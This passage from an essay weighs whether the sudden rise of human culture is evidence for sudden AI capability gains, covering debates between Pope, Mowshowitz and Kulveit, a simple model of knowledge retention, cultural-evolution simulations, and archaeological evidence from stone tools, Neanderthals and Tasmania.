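Suppose you start by giving G a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, their ratio is 19, so your odds rise to 19 to 4, or about 83%. If both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1 and you stay at 20%.

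Christiano's limit of 1/*p* applies here too, with *p* as the second probability. Christiano based his *p* on the idea that evolution was selecting for something else, while Pope bases his on the end of the reset and thinks it is close to 1. Someone who starts at 20% and puts *p* at 0.9 could move to no more than about 22%.

We have to estimate *p* as if we didn't know what happened, which is hard because most mechanisms look inevitable to people who have already seen the result. Before humans arose, a careful observer who knew that animals learn quickly and forget everything at death might have been 90% sure of a leap if they also knew that some species would eventually talk. Otherwise, 90% seems high.

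### The exploding cars

Pope uses an imagined case to show how a precedent can be uninformative. Engineers want to build very reliable cars, and none of their prototypes has ever burst into flames. Someone warns that the cars will start exploding when the engineers scale them up, because cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc, sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and find that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc and have been fitting landmines in place of hubcaps.

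Once they know this, the engineers can no longer treat EVO-Inc's crashes as a reason to fear explosions. Copying its precautions might even do harm. Based on EVO-Inc's crash data, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

Pope thinks AI could still take off quickly if AI systems begin to do AI research or gather their own training data, but he wants people to assess those possibilities using evidence from AI.

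The example is persuasive because the cause is obvious once the engineers have looked. Before then, a history of exploding cars was a good reason to worry. Researchers still disagree about what they have found in the case of the human leap, so it is hard to be as confident about its cause as the engineers are about the landmines.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz wrote his criticism after Pope's post won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He thought Pope's standard of evidence would rule out most arguments from past cases, because one can always find a difference in mechanism. Pope replied that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, and that he could learn nothing about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme, for example, from the dust on his pillow. Mowshowitz accepted the example but thought evolution and AI were much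 more closely related than that.

Pope agrees that AI progress and human evolution have some causes in common, since in both a stronger optimiser that runs for longer makes more progress. He thinks this implies only that existing trends in AI will continue as developers add compute. In evolution, he thinks it implies a leap, because culture suddenly put to use about nine orders of magnitude more optimisation. His own premises support a smaller figure. Nine orders of magnitude is a factor of a billion, which counts every update a brain makes in 20 years. If only 1 in 10,000 of those updates survives, the factor is about 100,000, or five orders of magnitude.

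Mowshowitz also challenged Pope's list of what a developer would have to do to repeat evolution's history. He asked why the inner learner would have to be deliberate, and why it would need billions of times more optimisation when being better than the outer process might be enough. Pope answered that the list covered only leaps with the same mechanism as the human one. This is consistent with what he had written, but it means that his argument, if it succeeds, removes only one reason to expect a leap in AI and gives no positive reason to expect gradual progress.

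Mowshowitz said of the car example that if a leading manufacturer really had used landmines as hubcaps, we would learn something about how far to trust manufacturers. Pope thought this assumed that whatever motivated the clowns also affects other companies, when the point of the example was that it doesn't.

Mowshowitz's most interesting objection was a thought experiment in which civilisation developed by slow, steady gains over millions of years. He argued that we would then surely expect something different from AI, so the leap that did happen must count as evidence. Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible. It would contradict nearly all his models of how optimising processes gain capabilities, and his view of AI's prospects would depend on details that Mowshowitz hadn't specified.

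Mowshowitz is right that if a gradual history would have made G less likely, a leap has to make it more likely. But the two effects can be very unequal. If a leap was certain given that G is true and 99% likely given that G is false, a gradual history would have disproved G, while the leap raises its odds by only about 1%. So Pope could accept the objection while barely weakening his argument, as long as he is right that a leap was nearly inevitable even if G is false.

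By the end of the exchange, this was almost the only thing they still disagreed about in using the human case as evidence. Mowshowitz said that if evolution's path really was that certain, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it so. He could, however, imagine humans taking off later, more slowly and by another route. He also said that people bring up evolution because the mechanisms weren't obvious to them before they looked at the outcome. This is the same problem as estimating *p* without knowing the result, and Pope's reply doesn't solve it.

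Pope reports that people often respond to his argument by replacing evolution with programmers in the analogy. Byrnes prefers a version like this. Pope rejects the revised analogy too, arguing that programmers choose a learning method for reasons quite unlike the reasons evolution produced one.

Pope does compare AI with individual brains, and Mowshowitz accused him of using human parallels when they pointed to good outcomes. Pope replies that brains and AI models share components that do similar jobs, whereas evolution has a different structure. For example, he argues that people learn from far less data than developers used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, so more data-efficient designs must exist. If developers found such a design, a change in the learning process could produce a large gain in AI, whatever we conclude about human evolution.

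### How far a learner runs before anything corrects it

A 2025 post, *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, tries to describe both positions in the same terms. It defines "optimization slack" as how much an inner learning process can do before the outer process corrects it. Evolution gets only one noisy piece of feedback on an animal's whole lifetime of learning, which is whether the animal reproduced, so by this definition it left its learners an enormous amount of slack.

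Soares's forecast then depends on AI development also having a lot of slack. Pope's argument becomes a claim that evolution had an unusual kind of slack, an information bottleneck between generations, which AI development lacks. In Byrnes's story, which the post borrows, a designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then stays away for 100,000 years, and the slack is Ev's absence.

The post describes culture as having reduced the slack between generations, but "slack" covers two different things: how rarely a learner receives correction and how much of its learning is wasted. A chess program that finds out only at the end of each long game whether it won gets little correction, but it can keep everything it learns. A pupil whose teacher corrects every line, but who forgets it all by morning, has the opposite problem. Culture reduced the waste, but it didn't make natural selection correct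 people any more often, and it let them change much more between corrections.

Waste matters most for the speed of capability gains. Infrequent correction has more to do with whether a system keeps doing what its designer wanted. The post suggests measuring slack by the number of computations an AI performs between rewarded actions. It also proposes training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their alignment carries over to a new situation. A test of Pope's explanation would instead have to vary how much each agent retains from one episode to the next.

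A commenter on the post doubted that slack is what divides the two sides. The commenter thought Pope and Christiano would change their minds if shown that AI development has a lot of slack, but that Yudkowsky and Soares would not change theirs if shown that it has little, because they worry about whether people can and will use whatever slack there is. The commenter still found the term useful because either side can ask whether the other means the amount of slack, people's ability to use it, or their willingness to use it.

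## Why did only humans take off, if other animals also learn from each other?

Pope's explanation starts with animals that lose everything they have learned when they die. Jan Kulveit objects that few animals are in that position. The young of many species learn by watching their parents, and some parents teach. Mothers also affect their offspring through hormones and pass on useful microbes, and a beaver may grow up beside a dam that earlier beavers built. Kulveit argues that passing information to the next generation is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved repeatedly.

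The list need not include a mother's microbes, which carry nothing that her brain has learned. But copying and teaching do pass on learning, so if a modest improvement in transmission was going to bring an enormous gain, some species should have got that gain long before humans did. Kulveit finds it suspicious that it was supposedly still available.

### Culture as a second search

Kulveit sketches a different order of events, in which our ancestors already had ways of passing on what they learned and used them as much as was worthwhile. Then something else made learning more valuable, and selection favoured people who passed on more. In that case, better transmission would be partly a result of humans' rise.

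The change Kulveit has in mind is the start of cultural evolution. People copy practices from one another with small variations, and some versions spread further than others. He describes this as a second evolutionary search, which runs on many brains at once, works faster than genetic selection and continues when any one person dies. It began when each person who had a practice passed it on to more than one other person on average, which is also the condition for a disease to become an epidemic. He credits this search with finding fire, symbolic communication, and specialisation and trade.

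In Pope's account, brains had already done the learning, and culture kept it from being lost. In Kulveit's, culture could also produce useful practices that no brain had learned. A group might end up with a good way of preparing food because families that used worse methods did badly, even if nobody ever worked out why it was good.

Kulveit illustrates this with a fantasy world in which anyone who can exactly repeat a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. In plain text, 128 bits is only 16 characters, so people there could always have passed the string on if they had known it. If somebody discovers it and teaches it to their children, who teach theirs, the families that know the spell would grow from one in a thousand people to half the population in about 17 generations, or 340 years.

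Someone who had studied those people beforehand would have seen no change in their brains or in how well they copied each other. A sudden gain can therefore come from a discovery, without an earlier improvement in capacity or retention. But the spell is an extreme case, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings of 128 bits and nobody would find the right one by guessing. Real discoveries often help a little even in a crude form, which makes them easier to find and their effects more gradual. For example, people could have kept a natural fire alight long before they could start one.

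Kulveit also warns against inferring the cause of the human rise from what people are like now. Human children are unusually good at learning from adults, which seems to support Pope, but this ability may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Kulveit estimates that people have lived with culture for around ten thousand generations, and selection has been adapting them to it. He compares this to the domestication of dogs. Chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but they don't exist because their wild ancestors had some hidden loyalty.

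### Do mirror neurons show that monkeys could copy more?

Kulveit cites mirror neurons as evidence that animals have ample capacity to pass on learning. These brain cells fire both when a monkey performs a certain kind of action, such as a precise grip, and when it sees someone else do the same. *Learning to understand others' actions* locates them in macaques in a part of the premotor cortex called F5 and an area of the inferior parietal lobule. Kulveit quotes a figure of about 10% for the share of neurons in the monkey's inferior frontal and inferior parietal cortex that have this property. He thinks they are an innovation for copying others and could carry a great deal of information from parent to child.

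Monkeys have mirror neurons but imitate little. Lyons called this a puzzle in *Reflections of other minds*, because the cells look ideal for imitation and yet "monkeys simply do not imitate".

Some monkeys can imitate. In *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*, Voelkl and Huber (2007) trained one marmoset to open a plastic box with a peculiar movement and let others watch. They then analysed 14 of the observers' movements, and a statistical classifier matched 13 to the trained animal's technique. *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread of Alternative Foraging Techniques* reported further signs of copying in vervet monkeys and suggested that scientists had been too quick to conclude that mirror neurons must be for something other than imitation.

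Other evidence has held up less well. *Neonatal Imitation in Rhesus Macaques* reported that newborn macaques matched some facial gestures for a few days after birth. But *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* describes a later re-analysis that found no support for the effect in data on all 163 infant macaques in such studies.

Researchers also disagree about where mirror neurons come from. Catmur, Press, Heyes and their co-authors argue that the cells arise through ordinary associative learning. A monkey sees its own hand close whenever it grips something, so its brain links the sight with the movement. If they are right, mirror neurons didn't evolve for copying parents, although they could still help with it. In people, according to *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, the brain areas that contain these cells seem to help with simple tasks, such as telling one type of grip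 from another, but not with working out what somebody intends. To learn a skill by watching, an animal also has to pick out which movements matter and put them in the right order.

Mirror neurons are weak evidence for Kulveit's argument, because the number of cells that respond to an action is a poor measure of how much an animal learns from watching it. But his general point doesn't depend on them, since there is plenty of other evidence that animals learn from one another.

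### Are the other channels full?

Pope replies that other animals already pass on roughly as much as their ways of learning from each other allow. Each generation gets a head start over what its genes alone would give it, but the head start stays about the same size, so useful knowledge doesn't grow any faster from one generation to the next. Humans became able to pass on an ever-growing amount, and only then could the speed at which brains learn affect how fast knowledge grew.

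Pope adds that he wasn't trying to explain why the leap happened to humans in particular. He thinks a large stock of wasted learning was necessary for it but not sufficient. A species might also need favourable surroundings, close attention to other members of its group and a life on land. Pope says that however many other conditions there are, AI won't repeat the human leap without a stock of wasted learning.

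Kulveit doesn't accept that animals already pass on as much as they can. He thinks they could often pass on more, but don't because the extra information isn't worth the effort. He also complains that Pope's claim has broadened from one specific waste, the loss of what brains learn, to unused resources in general. Kulveit asks whether the energy stored in wood would count, since people also gained access to that when they mastered fire. The broader claim is more likely to be true, but it is harder to refute and much less informative about AI.

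Pope's reply explains how animals can have culture without taking off, because a fixed head start never builds on itself. It doesn't explain why every other species' channel should be full at such a low level. This matters because his probability argument requires the human leap to have been nearly inevitable. If the leap also took a rare accident, it can be stronger evidence that sudden gains are a general feature of optimisation. If the leap had a probability of 0.3 on his account, someone who began with a 20% credence in that hypothesis could rise as high as 45%, instead of barely moving.

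### How a small change in retention could set off a take-off

A small made-up model can make the dispute more exact. Neither Pope nor Kulveit uses it, and its numbers are only an illustration. Let *L* be the amount that each generation discovers for itself, and *f* the fraction of all knowledge, old and new, that survives into the next generation. If one generation inherits *K*, the next inherits

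*f* × (*K* + *L*)

As with Pope's permanent stock, growth stops when losses equal additions. Here that happens at

*fL* / (1 − *f*)

Doubling everyone's ability to make discoveries only doubles this amount, while raising retention from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 11. Still, a species with either level of retention has culture but never takes off.

A plateau in a species' knowledge therefore doesn't prove that parents have reached a limit on how much they can pass on. In this model, parents can pass on any amount, but knowledge still levels off because some is lost each time.

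Now suppose that knowledge helps people make discoveries, so that a generation which inherits *K* discovers *L* + *aK*. The next generation then inherits

*f* × ((1 + *a*)*K* + *L*)

As long as *f*(1 + *a*) is below 1, the inheritance still levels off, at *fL* / (1 − *f*(1 + *a*)). At 1 it grows without limit, and above 1 it grows exponentially. If *a* is 0.05, meaning that each generation's inheritance leads to extra discoveries equal to 5% of that inheritance, the threshold is *f* = 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

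| Fraction kept (*f*) | Inheritance if knowledge doesn't aid discovery | Inheritance if *a* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1*L* | 1.1*L* |
| 0.90 | 9*L* | 16*L* |
| 0.94 | 16*L* | 72*L* |
| 0.95 | 19*L* | 380*L* |
| 0.96 | 24*L* | no limit, doubles about every 87 generations |
| 0.99 | 99*L* | no limit, doubles about every 18 generations |

Retention could rise slowly and steadily for a very long time and cross the threshold without any unusual event. Suppose two peoples start with nothing, one with *f* at 0.95 and the other at 0.96. After 100 generations, or 2,000 years, the first inherits about 84*L* and the second about 146*L*. After 1,000 generations, the first inherits about 349*L* and the second about 346,000*L*. On an evolutionary timescale the second people's growth looks like an explosion, but anyone living through the early part would have seen slow progress.

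The model may also explain Kulveit's puzzle about the untouched gain. A species that keeps half its knowledge gains only about 0.04*L* by keeping another percentage point. A species that keeps 90% gains more than 1*L* from the same improvement, even if knowledge doesn't help discovery. Selection can favour only changes that are useful at the time, so it may do little to push a species towards the threshold from far below.

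Greater capacity could still take a species past the threshold. At 0.95 retention, raising *a* from 0.05 to 0.06 is enough, and a better brain might do that by making more use of what others have found. Being better at discovering things unaided would not help a species cross, because *L* has no effect on the threshold. A single discovery could also raise *a* enough if, like a way of counting, it made many later discoveries easier.

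Real knowledge is less uniform than this. People lose difficult skills more readily than easy ones, so *f* may fall as knowledge becomes more complex, and *a* may fall as the easy discoveries run out. Either could stop growth again.

### What simulations of culture found

Biologists have built fuller models, which also give a large role to accurate copying. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group's stock of cultural traits, such as tools or techniques. The group starts with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each step it invents another simple trait, combines two traits, modifies one or loses one, and it tends to lose less useful traits first. Lewis and Laland varied the probability of each event and ran every combination ten times, for 5,000 steps each.

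Lewis and Laland found that culture became cumulative only if losses made up 50% of all events or fewer, with a large jump as their share fell from 50% to 40%. The loss rate accounted for 75% of the variation in their overall measure of cumulative culture, the rate of combination for 30%, and the rate of modification for 10%. These figures add up to more than 100% because they tested each rate separately. The rate of new invention had no significant effect.

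The design of the model explains some of this. If every step is either a gain or a loss, a group that loses traits on most steps will run out of them, so a threshold at one half is close to simple arithmetic. But loss was still the most important rate when Lewis and Laland let all four vary independently. Invention has little chance to matter, because the group can invent only simple traits from a short list. Lewis and Laland point out that nobody in the simulation can invent something complex from scratch, though they think there is little evidence that real people do either.

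Low losses didn't guarantee exponential growth, which also depended heavily on whether people built on the traits they already had or just added new ones. In two sets of runs with losses at 40%, Lewis and Laland assumed that events come faster as a group acquires more traits, an assumption that plays a similar role to *a* in the smaller model. The number of traits levelled off when new inventions made up half of all gains, but grew exponentially when they made up only a sixth and the group mostly modified and combined existing traits.

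When Lewis and Laland wrote, they knew of no measurements of how accurately different species pass on what they learn. So there was no direct evidence for Pope's view that other animals' channels are full, or for the alternative that they are just below a threshold.

### How brains and culture could enlarge each other

Lewis and Laland take the accuracy of copying as given, so they don't explain how a species would come to copy well. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) let brains and learning evolve together. Their simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, which they equate to the five or six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

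A bigger brain makes an individual more likely to die, but it can hold more knowledge, which helps the individual survive and breed. An individual can learn alone, and it learns more this way if its brain is bigger. It can also learn from another individual, acquiring on average a fixed fraction of what that individual knows. Because copying varies by chance, some learners end up knowing more than the individual they copied, and the next generation can then choose to copy them.

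Under the right conditions, this produces a feedback loop. Knowledge helps meet the energy needs of bigger brains, which can hold more knowledge. Groups with more knowledge can also support more members, so learners have more people to copy.

Muthukrishna and colleagues counted culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge without learning from others. In simulations that began with social learners, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. In simulations that began with solitary learners, which the researchers consider more realistic, accuracy had to be close to 100%. They deliberately made conditions difficult for social learning, so these thresholds may be too high.

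Social learning had trouble getting started because it is a bad strategy when nobody knows much. Even in simulation runs that began with social learners, solitary learners soon took over, and copying became useful only after they had discovered enough. But if solitary learners were too good at learning on their own, few individuals needed to copy. Cumulative culture was most likely to evolve from ancestors who were inventive, but not so inventive that they could manage without copying each other.

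The take-off also required an environment where knowledge brought large benefits, and only mild differences in how many offspring individuals had. When the most knowledgeable individuals had far more offspring than everyone else, brains grew quickly through solitary learning, but the populations lost the variety they needed to switch to copying others, and many died out.

This answers Kulveit's puzzle better than a full channel does. A large gain can fail to evolve if the steps towards it bring no benefit. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) similarly suggests that precise copying may evolve only under stricter or rarer conditions than rough copying, which would explain why many animals learn socially but few build up culture. Culture can also accumulate to some extent without taking off. *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning* mentions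 cranes and hoofed animals whose migration routes improved over generations.

The simulation doesn't show how our ancestors got past the early stage. Joseph Henrich, one of the researchers behind it, speculates that coming down from the trees helped. In his account, living on the ground freed their hands for tools and let them watch each other more closely. It also exposed them to predators, so they gathered in larger groups, where pair bonds became more common and more relatives could help with slow-growing children. If that is roughly right, the human take-off depended on several changes that had little to do with intelligence.

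### Can capacity and transmission be separated?

The feedback loop makes it hard to tell how much brains and culture each contributed. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, a bigger brain is always better at solitary learning, even if it evolved because of culture. Both explanations therefore predict that a modern human will learn better than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts was looking for a large difference between individual humans and apes as evidence, but even that wouldn't show that better brains came first.

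The loop can also run backwards. A species that relies on copying needs accurate transmission and plenty of knowledge to support brains that use a lot of energy. Muthukrishna and colleagues predict that if it lost either, selection would favour smaller brains.

A talent for imitation belongs to a single brain, so it counts as raw capacity, but it mainly affects what the next generation inherits. We can still distinguish improvements that helped people find out more for themselves from those that helped knowledge last and build up. In the small model, only the second kind can start an unlimited rise.

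Language is an example of how much a change in transmission can do. Kulveit compares it to plugging a modem into an old telephone line. The wire could always carry far more information than a voice call used, and a better code made use of the spare capacity. Language lets people discuss things that are out of sight and pool what they know with others alive at the same time. It can also make copying more reliable, because a listener who mishears part of a familiar word can usually still recognize it.

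A fairly small gain in accuracy makes a large difference for a skill with many steps. If a learner gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, they will get an entire ten-step skill right about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%.

One reader answered Kulveit that without symbolic language, none of the channels he had listed could carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit thought this helped his case, since a language is more like a piece of code than a larger quantity of data, and new code can arrive suddenly and make many other things possible. He thinks a group of wild apes taught sign language might well keep it and do better as a result. If so, their brains are already good enough for language, and they lack only the language itself.

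Pope can accept that language was the trigger, but he and Kulveit would still draw different lessons for AI. Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training, while Kulveit thinks the waste is obvious, because GPT-4 forgets what a user has taught it as soon as they open another chat. Kulveit mainly concludes that nobody understands the human case well enough to rule out a similar surprise in AI. If anything, he thinks a sudden rise in AI is more likely because culture found one large gain after another so quickly.

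This explanation works even if language developed gradually. Each improvement might have helped people retain slightly more knowledge, but the gains would have stayed modest until people accumulated knowledge faster than they lost it.

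## What does the record of prehistory and history show?

If better brains alone drove human progress, achievements should have closely followed brain growth. They should instead have followed improvements in teaching and copying if progress came from preserving knowledge. Archaeologists can date skulls and tools, but they can only infer how people taught each other.

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
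| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya |
| 2 to 1.8 million | *Homo erectus*, with a larger brain than earlier species |
| 1.75 million | First hand-axes |
| 1.5 to 1 million | Possible use of fire (certain by 780,000 years ago) |
| 600,000 | Stone tools become more complex than people seem able to invent alone |
| 300,000 | First *Homo sapiens* |
| 60,000 | Main spread of *Homo sapiens* out of Africa |
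| 12,000 | First farming |
| 5,000 | First writing |

The dates for early tools, *Homo erectus* and fire come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), a review of the African evidence. The date of 600,000 years comes from *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024). The last four dates are the usual round figures.

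### Long delays

Hand-axes fit the capacity explanation best, because they appeared soon after *Homo erectus*, which had a larger brain than earlier species. But *Homo erectus* also walked more efficiently, and Key suggests that people may have taken up such heavy tools only once they could carry them a long way without using much energy.

The next delay is harder to explain by raw capacity. *Homo erectus* had its larger brain for more than a million years before stone tools became much more complex. Brains kept growing during that time, and according to Key they grew within species as well as from one species to the next. Brain shapes with features like those of *Homo sapiens* appeared in the Middle Pleistocene (about 774,000 to 129,000 years ago), the same period in which tools changed. Better brains could therefore still explain the change in tools if the important improvement came late.

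That answer doesn't explain why farming began so long after our own species appeared. About 290,000 years, or more than 14,000 generations, passed between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farms. Even if the last important change in the brain came as late as 60,000 years ago, people with modern brains lived for 2,400 generations without farming.

The transmission reading has a similar problem. If people were already building on each other's toolmaking 600,000 years ago, they did so for almost 30,000 generations before anyone farmed. Such a slow start is hard to reconcile with Pope's claim that capability began to rise at the speed of learning once people could pass some of it on. His account needs something like the retention threshold from the previous section, so that people could accumulate some knowledge for a very long time without a rapid rise in capability.

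### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault measured a tool's complexity by counting the steps needed to make it. They used 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*.

ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes how researchers estimated what a toolmaker could manage without inherited knowledge. They looked at tools made by apes, experiments in which untrained people chipped stone, and random flaking. These usually took 1 to 6 steps. Tools from before 1.8 million years ago took 2 to 4 steps, and those from then until 600,000 years ago took 4 to 7, hardly beyond the baseline. Later tools took 5 to 18.

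The untrained volunteers had modern brains, yet they made tools no more complex than those from two million years ago. This is good evidence that a modern brain isn't enough for complex toolmaking. However, the experiment may understate what untrained people can do, because volunteers have far less time and motivation than someone who needs sharp tools to eat.

Longer sequences also require more accurate copying. At 90% accuracy per step, a learner would make a four-step tool correctly about 66% of the time, but an 18-step tool only 15% of the time.

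Alex Mesoudi, an anthropologist who studies cultural evolution, points out in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* that people may have built up knowledge of ropes, nets or wooden structures much earlier. Because those things rot and leave little evidence, 600,000 years ago is the latest likely start of cumulative culture.

Simple skills seem to have lasted well even before then. The Oldowan was an early tradition of striking sharp flakes from stones. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill. But untrained people can make tools of similar complexity, so somebody could have reinvented the technique whenever a group forgot it.

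### How did teaching change?

Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, tried to date changes in teaching by studying 103 innovations, from stone hammers to burial and bows. For each one, they asked what kind of teaching, at its simplest, would reliably pass it on. They scored 19 features of the lesson from 0 to 4, including how closely the learner had to watch, whether the steps had to come in order, and who taught whom. They then asked specialists for their own scores and changed about 12% of the entries.

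On their account, the main method from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago was deliberate demonstration, in which an expert might slow down or exaggerate a movement. From about 300,000 years ago, it was demonstration with explanation. Explaining something without doing it became necessary for some traits only after about 75,000 years ago. The researchers found no abrupt change, though they call the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago a tipping point for modern language. They think a pattern this gradual is incompatible with the idea that a single biological change produced the modern mind.

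The study infers the dates for teaching from the dates for tools. If a trait must be explained to be learned and first appears 300,000 years ago, the method dates explanation to that time too, though people might have been explaining things for much longer. The study therefore can't show whether better teaching led to new inventions or the other way round.

The list of traits is useful in its own right. Sorting it by the researchers' time periods gives a rough rate of innovation.

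| Years ago | New traits | New traits per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million to 2 million | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 to 300,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 300,000 to 200,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 11 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 50,000 to the end of the list | 27 | 54 |

The other seven traits go back to 3.3 million years ago. Of the 103 traits on the list, 52 appear in the last 100,000 years, or 3% of the time covered. *Homo sapiens* appeared long before then, which counts against the idea that brain size alone determined how quickly new traits appeared. But the list divides recent traits more finely, and ten of the 52 are varieties of painting, engraving and carving.

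Colagè and d'Errico found no significant link between how well a trait survives in the ground and how early it appears. This suggests that uneven preservation doesn't explain the timing of the traits on their list, but the test can't include inventions that left no trace. They also cite research on present-day African foragers, who can leave very little lasting evidence of their symbolic lives.

### Did Neanderthal tools stand still?

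Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. People often say that their tools hardly changed. If so, a large brain wasn't enough to produce a sudden gain in capability, although their brains may have lacked something that size doesn't measure.

The step counts complicate the comparison. Scientific American reports that Neanderthal tools took between 9 and 13 steps to make, well above the baseline. Some were more complex than the tools our own species was making at the time. To make a Levallois point, for example, a Neanderthal first struck several flakes off a block of stone, shaping it so that another blow would release a point of the right form.

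So Neanderthals weren't limited to tools that one person could invent alone. But the range of 9 to 13 steps doesn't show how fast their toolmaking changed, because it combines tools of different ages. Colagè and d'Errico's list includes many new traits after 100,000 years ago, but it doesn't sort them by species, so it doesn't show whether Neanderthals fell behind.

Neanderthals never farmed or wrote, but neither did *Homo sapiens* while Neanderthals were alive. The two also interbred, so they may have learned from each other. Neanderthals disappeared 28,000 years before the first farms, so there is no way to know what they would have done in a warmer climate or in larger numbers.

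### What Tasmania lost

Tasmania is a better test because its people belonged to our own species. They walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that they then lost valuable skills. He lists bone tools, cold-weather clothing, barbed spears and nets among the technologies they had probably either lost or never developed by the time Europeans arrived. He counts about 24 items in their whole toolkit, while people on the mainland had hundreds more.

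The evidence is clearest for bone tools. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago. By 3,500 years ago there were none. The loss of fishing is less certain. Fish bones vanish from the Tasmanian record about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

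His explanation is that a small population has fewer experts to copy. Suppose *N* people all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, and the typical copy falls short by an amount *α*. Copies also vary, and *β* measures how much. By luck or experiment, the best of the *N* copies will on average be *β*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the typical one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that person, so in each round the group's average skill changes by

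−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The skill improves if this is positive and decays if it is negative. The number of learners needed to prevent decay depends on the ratio of *α* to *β*, which reflects how hard the skill is to copy.

| *α* divided by *β* | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 8 | about 1,670 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and older people, and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 800 learners for each skill. A skill with a ratio of 8 would keep improving in a connected population of 4,000 learners but slowly disappear among 800. A skill with a ratio of 6 would improve in both. This fits the record, in which Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer while the bone tools disappeared.

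In this model, the society retains less even though each pupil copies as well as before, so retention depends on a group's size and connections as well as the quality of its teaching.

Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave up some tools because they no longer needed them. Grease and ochre, for example, might have protected them from the weather better than clothes. Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder place with similar resources but had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it unlikely that all the losses were sensible responses to the climate, although some might have been.

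Henrich's explanation in terms of population size is more doubtful. *Cumulative cultural evolution and demography* objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners. These assumptions matter because going from 800 learners to 4,000 raises the best copy by 1.6*β* only if there is always a small chance of a much better result, as in Henrich's distribution. If results were spread evenly between a worst and a best possible level, the same increase would raise the expected best by only a thousandth of the range.

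Henrich's model also assumes that everyone can learn from the best person in the whole population. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, gave learners realistically small networks and found that total population then has little effect under a wide range of conditions. The size of a learner's network and the rate of copying errors usually matter more. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) rejects population size as an explanation for changes in Tasmania and for much older ones.

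These criticisms weaken Henrich's explanation for why skills disappeared more than they weaken the evidence that some did. Bone tools are still missing from the later record, and nobody in this dispute attributes their absence to a change in Tasmanian brains.

Henrich later used stranded explorers to make a related point in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. In 1861, Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in inland Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived. They had been eating nardoo, a local fern, probably without the preparation that makes it safe. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. All 129 men of John Franklin's 1845 expedition died in the Canadian Arctic, in a region where Inuit had long raised families.

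The explorers had modern brains and strong reasons to think hard, but they couldn't work out in a few seasons what local people had learned from earlier generations. These cases show how much people depend on knowledge passed down to them. Brains matter too, since a chimpanzee adopted by the same hosts would not have learned from them how to prepare the fern.

### Farming and industry

The largest accelerations came after brains had stopped changing much. Genes kept changing, and Key mentions that the ability to digest milk as an adult spread among herders, but this ability doesn't make people more inventive.

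*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits three periods of steady growth (hunting, farming and industry) to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled roughly every 220,000 years in the hunting period and every 900 years in the farming period. The fitted doubling time for industry alone is about 6 years, but world output has never doubled that fast because, in Hanson's fit, the world economy is still a mixture of farming and industry.

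In Hanson's model, farming replaced hunting, which made the change abrupt. Industry worked alongside farming, so that change was smoother. He tentatively suggested that another growth mode could follow within a century.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation that needs no separate modes. More people have more ideas, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. For most of history, better technology also fed more people, so population rose along with it. If *P* is the population and *g* a constant, then

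growth per year = *g* × *P*²

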